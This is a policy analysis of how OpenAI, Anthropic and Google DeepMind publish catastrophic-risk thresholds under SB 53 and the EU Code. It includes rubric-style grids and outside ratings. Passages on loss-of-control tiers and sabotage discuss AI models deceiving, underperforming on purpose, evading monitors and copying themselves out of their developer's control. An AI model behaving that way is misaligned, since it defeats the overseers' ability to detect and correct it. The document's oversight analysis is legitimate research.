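OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the longer one that the EU Code requires. OpenAI keeps its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI defines severe harm here using California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It describes three tiers of ability for three of the four risks in the EU Code.

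| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Matches public resources, or gives material help with known methods | Gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to larger operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a broad goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Offers little beyond public information, or minor help to experts | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without people |
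| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many forms of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None published | None published | None published |

The examples beside the tiers add some detail to the published threat models by giving a better idea of what kind of help would matter. Like the Preparedness Framework, the new document does not specify which steps novices fail at. A tier 1 model can already give step-by-step guidance and deal with common problems. Help from a tier 2 model resembles talking to a specialist, and a novice can use it to solve problems. OpenAI had singled out step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting as risky in June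 2025, so the important distinction now seems to be how accurate the help is and who can use it.

The second weapons tier uses the same novice, 2021 baseline and known threats as the high threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the new document's figures for severe harm are many times smaller. If OpenAI had derived the threshold from the amount of harm, a change this large would probably have moved it. OpenAI could reply that a single novice with a biological weapon might cause more harm than either figure. It says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it publishes no calculation that would settle the matter.

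OpenAI's September description of Astra closely matches tier 3 for cyberattacks, the highest in the May table. The EU Code requires at least one tier that a model has not reached, so if Astra is in tier 3, OpenAI would need to add a fourth.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release handles influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. That may be true, since a campaign's effect depends heavily on who runs it and how many people it reaches. But the Code lists manipulation as one of four compulsory risks, and it does not let companies use other criteria instead of tiers for those risks. The full version for the AI Office may include a manipulation tier that the public summary lacks. If it doesn't, OpenAI has not yet met this part of the Code.

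The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. They are hard to test because a model in tier 2 could, by definition, reliably evade a variety of evaluations. OpenAI can partly address this by instructing a model to hide flaws or underperform and checking whether its monitors detect it. Such a test would show what the model can conceal on request, but would be weaker evidence of whether it would conceal anything without being told to.

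OpenAI argues that the risk from nuclear weapons "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Much of the necessary expertise is secret, and a weapon also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. Anthropic gave a similar reason in its February Risk Report for leaving nuclear weapons out. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks with national security officials, but its second and third weapons tiers cover only biological and chemical threats. SB 53 and the EU Code also cover nuclear weapons.

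OpenAI also seems to read its duties on internal models narrowly. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its framework to internal models "in some cases", and only for risks from models getting around oversight. The law's wording appears to cover the risk of an employee misusing an internal model to make a weapon, but OpenAI's framework might not.

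### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its older policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for voluntary commitments. Anthropic said it would use the new framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and the older policy to set out what it believes best practice should be.

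Anthropic's compliance framework, which it wrote for regulators, has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control. The company's current Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its weapons thresholds no longer include radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone who reads only the better-known policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic has no tiers for these risks.

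Anthropic says its current policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate frameworks. This separation makes sense because a disaster that kills 60 people is different from one that destabilises the world, but it also affects which promises have legal force. SB 53's duty to justify material changes and its ban on misleading statements about compliance apply to the framework a company publishes under the law. The law's broader ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would also cover Anthropic's other documents.

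When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped its unilateral commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It publicly explained why, but the change shows how much the law's protection depends on which document contains a commitment.

The rules seem to have led companies to write more, but not much more precisely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. These frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. OpenAI's tiers, for example, contain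 no test scores or probabilities.

### Voluntary testing and classified work

Some governments had access to models before any of these laws applied. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Later that year, it and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

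Access to a model helps officials assess what the AI can do, which is one part of a threat model. It does not show them why the company chose a particular threshold or how likely the company thinks an attack is. Government testers may be able to estimate that likelihood better than the company can, because they can draw on intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. A company's threat model could therefore differ from a government's, and outsiders might not see either one.

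Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to test whether its models could reveal dangerous information. In 2025 the two announced a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier's existence is public, but a list of exactly what it flags could help an attacker.

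This arrangement reaches a reader that the EU's rules may not. If the details of a nuclear threat model are classified in the United States, an American company has a legal reason to withhold them from the AI Office. The AI Office might then have a complete account of a biological pathway and almost nothing on a nuclear one.

Anthropic promises in its policy to give policymakers the most concerning pathways to novel weapons, along with recommendations for early detection and response. Officials would get the kind of detail that Anthropic withholds from the public, and could use it to watch for warning signs at steps the company cannot see. But the policy does not specify a date or recipients. The promise also applies to the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic says its models have not reached, so the company may not consider the work due yet.

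The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. These measures mostly change how companies supervise themselves. An auditor might see a company's full threat models, but officials would see them only if the auditor or the company shared them.

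### What officials are known to have received

The US and UK institutes published results from their 2024 joint tests, which is good evidence that they received access to models. The nuclear classifier is similar evidence for the Department of Energy. Neither the tests nor the classifier shows that a company handed over its own threat models.

The evidence about legal filings is weaker. On the standard schedule, a large developer should have sent California about three summaries of internal risk in the first nine months of 2026, but the summaries are confidential and companies can choose a different schedule. OpenAI calls its public document a summary, which implies that a fuller EU Framework exists. Under the Code, OpenAI should have sent the fuller version to the AI Office, but the summary doesn't state whether it did. The fuller version should also contain OpenAI's forecast of when its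 models will pass the next tier, which is missing from the public one.

Officials may also have other material. In 2025 Anthropic planned to give government safety institutes its sensitive list of weapons-related abilities, and it has promised to share specific pathways with policymakers. It could have done both without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is not strong evidence either way.

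From January 2027, California will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. The law does not require the report to cover the summaries of internal risk. The report could show that companies are reporting incidents, but it will probably not reveal which threat models they have given the state.

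## How much of the reasoning an outsider can reconstruct

Outsiders cannot read the filings that California and the EU receive, so they have to check a threshold using public documents. This section uses the rationale checklist to test how much of the reasoning those documents contain. The test case is giving non-experts help with known biological weapons, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold that covers it.

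Each answer gets one of three marks. "Answered" means a reader could repeat the developer's answer and argue with it. "Partly" means the developer gives the right kind of answer but leaves out something a reader would need to test it. "Absent" means the developer has published no answer. A few of the answers could reasonably be marked differently.

### Known biological weapons in late 2026

Most of the answers come from Anthropic's policy and Risk Reports, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The rest come from system cards and older papers.

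| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Answered: current policy | Answered: Preparedness Framework | Partly: current framework |
| What harm, and how large? | Answered: February Risk Report | Answered: Preparedness Framework | Partly: current framework |
| By which steps? | Partly: 2025 report on stronger safeguards | Partly: 2024 biology study | Absent |
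| Which step blocks the harm today? | Partly: February Risk Report | Partly: June 2025 biology statement | Absent, though the 2024 framework had a partial answer |
| What does the AI add, and where? | Partly: February Risk Report | Partly: Frontier Governance Framework | Partly: Gemini 3 Pro report |
| How likely is the harm, with and without the AI? | Partly: February Risk Report | Absent | Absent |
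| Why is the threshold there? | Absent | Absent | Partly: current framework |

Of the 21 answers, four are full, eleven are partial and six are missing.

Anthropic is clear about the actor and the harm but vaguer about the steps between them. Biosecurity staff from Deloitte spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 and noted substantially increased risk in "certain parts" of the pathway to a weapon. They also found errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding. Anthropic reasonably doesn't name the parts where risk increased, but it also doesn't say whether they include the parts where people usually fail. If they don't, the increased risk matters much less.

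The best public evidence on what the AI adds is Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a weapon. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times the baseline, below the stated threshold for stronger safeguards. People with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.7 times the baseline, and Anthropic left that model under its lighter protections. So in practice Anthropic tightened its safeguards somewhere between 1.7 and 2.53 times the baseline, although other tests also influenced the decision. The two models' margins of error overlap, with Sonnet 4's range reaching up to 53% and Opus 4's reaching down to 50%.

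The headline uplift figure for known weapons came from a model that was already nine months old when Anthropic reported these figures in February 2026. Anthropic sensibly saves these expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections, so it had not repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time.

Anthropic claims that AI could materially raise the chance of an attack but doesn't estimate by how much. To support the claim, it links to a paper on GovAI's website about converting capability tests into risk assessments, but it doesn't adopt an estimate from the paper.

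Evidence of real attempts would help an outsider reconstruct the reasoning. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering seven areas, including biological misuse. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they weren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how often people attempt such misuse.

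OpenAI puts the actor, the baseline and the harm in a single table, which makes the first two the easiest to find. Its category covers access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work, but OpenAI doesn't say which matters more. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat model behind each category, and OpenAI publishes the resulting thresholds.

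OpenAI gets no credit for explaining its choice of threshold, though a more generous marker might give it some. Its high level is for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and its critical level is for those that open up new ones. This explains why there are two levels, but not why "meaningful" help for a novice counts as a significant increase, or how much help is meaningful.

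Google DeepMind describes the actor by resources and does not mention skill, so a well-trained person acting alone and an untrained group with some money could both qualify. It measures uplift against a world without generative AI and sets its threshold at additional expected harm "at severe scale" in its "reference scenarios". Since April 2026 it has also used a lower level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The table of thresholds does not quantify "significant" or "severe", and the scenarios are private.

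Still, Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a rule for placing a threshold, although outsiders can't apply it without seeing the paths to harm. The framework's "rationale" column only explains the recommended level of security. For example, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This is a good reason not to demand stronger security, but it doesn't show how much help from the model would be too much.

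### Combining the documents

A reader needs about fifteen documents to fill in the grid as far as it goes.

- **Anthropic, seven:** the current policy, the 2025 policy, the 2025 report on stronger safeguards, the two Risk Reports, the newest system card and the threat intelligence report.
- **OpenAI, five:** the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, the 2024 biology study, the June 2025 statement and the system card for ChatGPT agent.
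- **Google DeepMind, three:** the current framework, the 2024 framework and the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's shorter list is not an advantage, because it is short mainly for lack of published reasoning.

The documents are not always consistent with each other. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared its models with the online resources of 2023, while the February Risk Report describes uplift beyond what is "currently available" on the public internet. The second baseline rises every year and may also include other companies' chatbots. In the February description of the weapons trial, the control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and other companies' models are not mentioned.

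The most serious conflict is between Anthropic's two Risk Reports. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among the protections on its stronger models. The August report showed that the filters had not been running for about 50,000 contractors vetted by outside vendors, and The Next Web reports that the gap lasted until April 2026. A careful reader of the February report would have accepted a premise that was false at the time and could not have detected the error from the text.

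OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm with very different figures, and a reader can't tell which one OpenAI had in mind when it set the threshold.

Google DeepMind published its report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, five months before it introduced the lower level for weapons. A reader can therefore learn from the report that the model fell short of the full threshold, but not whether it would have reached the lower level.

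### What would fill the blanks

For four of the six missing answers, the developers indicate that they have relevant private material. Google DeepMind has its scenarios, which probably cover the steps and the obstacles, and it has estimated the harm in each scenario. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons. A reviewer with access could confirm that these estimates exist and judge their quality.

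The other two are Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasons for placing the threshold where they did. Neither company has mentioned a private document that contains them. One may exist, or the companies may have chosen a level that seemed sensible to the experts involved. In the second case, private access would not help much, because there would be nothing more to read.

Some of the partial answers would be easy to complete. Anthropic could add one sentence restoring the funding and time limit of the attacker in its threat model. The laboratory steps at which novices fail should stay private, but developers could help readers judge the threshold by publishing a range for the number of people who attempt an attack each year, or for the share of them who fail for lack of skill.

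### Anthropic in 2023, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published the most, so its documents best show how much the public record has grown. The 2023 column covers the first version of its policy. The 2025 column covers version 2.2 of the policy, the report on stronger safeguards, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.

| Question | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Absent | Answered, with funding and time | Answered, with less detail |
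| What harm, and how large? | Answered | Partly | Answered |
| By which steps? | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Which step blocks the harm today? | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| What does the AI add, and where? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| How likely is the harm, with and without the AI? | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Why is the threshold there? | Absent | Absent | Absent |

In 2023 Anthropic gave a scale for catastrophe and listed ways a model might contribute to one, but had not yet worked out its threat models for biological weapons. Five answers were missing then, but only two were missing by mid-2025, largely because Anthropic had explained an actual decision, to put Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections.

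The gains since then have been smaller. The February 2026 Risk Report added some evidence on harm and likelihood, but the policy no longer includes its 2025 details about the attacker. A reader in late 2026 therefore must consult a superseded policy for the most exact description of the attacker Anthropic is worried about, without knowing whether it still applies.

Anthropic also published more of its reasoning as its commitments weakened. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its protections weren't ready. At the time, it had published almost no reasoning about biological weapons. By 2026 it had published much more, but had given up the unilateral commitment to which that reasoning might have applied. Critics who want binding rules and critics who want better arguments could therefore disagree about whether things had improved.

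None of the three columns contains an explanation of why the threshold is set where it is. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023 and could have added one in any of those revisions.

### Sabotage

Anthropic's threat model for sabotage by its own AI models answers the same questions much better. It fully covers the actor, the steps, the obstacles and what the AI adds. Its answers on the size and likelihood of the harm are partial, since Anthropic uses words such as "low" and one illustrative percentage. The threat model doesn't explain where the threshold sits.

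The February Risk Report devotes about 45 pages to sabotage and 17 to known weapons. It assesses each of the eight sabotage pathways separately and includes one more assessment for pathways that don't fit the list. It has nothing comparable for weapons.

This openness lets critics assess individual claims. thezvi accepts some of the August report's numbered claims and rejects others. He points out that breaking the risk into probability, harm and the share that safeguards miss is only an "accounting identity", which is true by definition and so can't support the conclusion by itself. He finds the argument about misalignment in narrow situations weak because it relies mostly on Anthropic's experience. He is also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of the company's control, and objects that the company has little reason to assume the harm would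 be limited if one did.

Even so, he says several of the claims are hard for an outsider to evaluate. Anthropic has published the structure of the argument, but the logs, test transcripts and monitoring results that support it are mostly private. A reader can see which claims the argument depends on but can't tell whether they are true. For known weapons, a reader often can't even identify the claims.

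### Publishing a conclusion and publishing a reason

In the invented fraud example, a developer that announces only a 3% threshold hasn't explained why it chose that number. It could add that a higher success rate would cost victims too much, but that reason would sound equally plausible for a threshold of 2% or 5%. Readers can't test it without the figures behind it.

Developers often publish reasons that readers can't test. In the tests of automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, for example, a score below 0.6 on one set of tasks would have let Anthropic rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic published the score and the threshold, and explained that the threshold came from the judgement of the person who designed the tests. It then concluded, from other evidence, that the model could not yet work at that level. This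 openness is commendable, but readers still can't judge whether 0.6 was the right threshold or how much weight to give the model's passing it.

METR's review of this section shows why the difference matters. METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it, relying instead on reassuring outside evidence. The reasoning will carry over to the next model, but similar evidence may not be available yet.

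Rewording a threshold can also make it harder to trace a conclusion to its reason. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from giving significant help to replacing scarce specialists, and explained the change in one line on its policy page. Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the threshold.

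Under the February wording, that sentence would have met part of the test. It might not have met all of it, because the weapon also had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic didn't say what kind of weapon the model could help with. The timing may not be suspicious, since Anthropic could have decided before it saw any results that replacing an expert was the better measure. But the brief reason it gave is equally consistent with the results having prompted the change.

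thezvi has a general expectation about cases like this. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He expects the reverse as well, that companies will act on a model that is plainly dangerous even if it technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions on this basis. His worry is that the point of a threshold was to settle the matter in advance, before a company had a product waiting.

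According to the policy page, Risk Reports will "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the two reports give their ratings in words, so a reader in February could learn that the risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible" without learning whether that meant an annual chance of one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Outside assessments of the companies

Several groups have assessed how companies manage or disclose risk, and each measures something different from the rationale checklist.

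METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each contained. The elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. METR did not intend the comparison as a score.

SaferAI, the French non-profit that criticised Anthropic's 2024 policy, does give scores. Its 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, marks twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. SaferAI's public ratings of individual companies use the same approach, so the paper and the ratings are not independent assessments.

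The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. A panel of independent experts uses public information and companies' survey answers to grade each company in six areas, including its risk assessments, the harms its current products cause, its governance and its plans for controlling far more capable systems.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether a company discloses each of 100 facts about its models and how people use them. Many of these facts, such as the source of the training data and the amount of energy the company used, are unrelated to catastrophe.

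| Assessment | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, December 2025 | Presence of nine elements in twelve frameworks | Six companies have all nine |
| SaferAI ratings, July 2025 | Quality of risk management on paper | Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 18% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | The same, for twelve companies | Scores from 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Experts' grades for overall conduct | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C |
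| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure of 100 facts about models | Average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |

If each full answer in the first grid scores one point and each partial answer half a point, Anthropic gets 4 out of 7, OpenAI 3.5 and Google DeepMind 2. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank the three companies in the same order, which gives some support to these marks. But all three assessments reward companies for publishing more, so they could agree and still be wrong about whose reasoning is best.

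The results also agree about the largest gap. Stelling and colleagues found that almost none of the companies define in numbers how much risk they will tolerate. Without a tolerance, nobody can explain why a threshold is set where it is, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't explain this. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practice already in use at any of the twelve. Much of the shortfall is therefore in practices that at least one company already follows.

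The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release don't reliably show how a model will perform in the real world. If so, readers would have to take the link between test scores and harm on trust, even if a company published every result and pass mark.

### Why a high score need not help

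In METR's comparison, the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Google DeepMind's is correctly ticked for "capability thresholds", but an outsider can't see the scenarios that define its weapons threshold. Someone who treated the nine ticks as a grade would rank Google DeepMind level with Anthropic, which has published far more of its reasoning on the same threat.

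A framework can also look more precise than others without being better justified. In METR's collection of excerpts, Microsoft sorts help with known weapons by the attacker's background. Helping a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a science degree, counts as high risk, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person counts as critical. Anthropic and OpenAI have a single level for novices with some technical background. Microsoft's version would probably earn more credit for detail, but its excerpts don't include a reason for separating low-skilled from medium-skilled attackers.

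The Transparency Index is also a poor guide to the reasoning behind threat models, because it measures the disclosure of facts that matter to customers, researchers and regulators. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in 2025, the highest of any company, but is not among the twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks on METR's list from the same month. A reader could learn almost nothing from IBM's score about why a company considers a certain level of biological skill dangerous.

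The Safety Index's overall grades combine six areas, so a company with good whistleblowing rules and few harmful products can make up for threat models that nobody outside can examine. The index's specific findings, such as the lack of quantitative thresholds noted in the summer 2026 edition, are more useful than the overall grades to someone checking a threshold.

### Objections to the scoring

Companies' most common complaint is that outsiders see only part of what they do. Google DeepMind responded to the July 2025 Safety Index by saying that its safety work went well beyond what the index had captured. This is very likely true, and the grid above has the same limitation, because four of the six blanks concern material the developers appear to have. But the complaint is a weak defence of the reasoning, because a company that wants credit for a private analysis can let a reviewer read it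 and publish a verdict, as Anthropic has done with METR.

A better objection is that Stelling and colleagues borrowed their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have decades of failures to count. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A company that invented a probability to satisfy the criterion would score higher but might mislead its readers. The reply is that a company can state its tolerance, the largest risk it would accept, even if it can't measure the risk it is running. It would then have to admit how uncertain any comparison between the two is.

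Scoring only the frameworks has also become less informative. An assessor who read only Anthropic's 2026 policy would mark the company down for omitting reasoning that it had published in its Risk Reports. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the 2024 revision of the policy. A similar assessment of the 2026 policy would probably lower the rating again, even though outsiders can now read more of Anthropic's threat analysis than ever.

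Changes to the assessments also make companies' scores hard to compare across years. The Transparency Index revised many of its questions for 2025, so part of the fall from 58 to 40 reflects a harder test rather than a change in company behaviour. Readers comparing two safety frameworks face a similar problem, because they have to work out whether the danger changed or only its definition.
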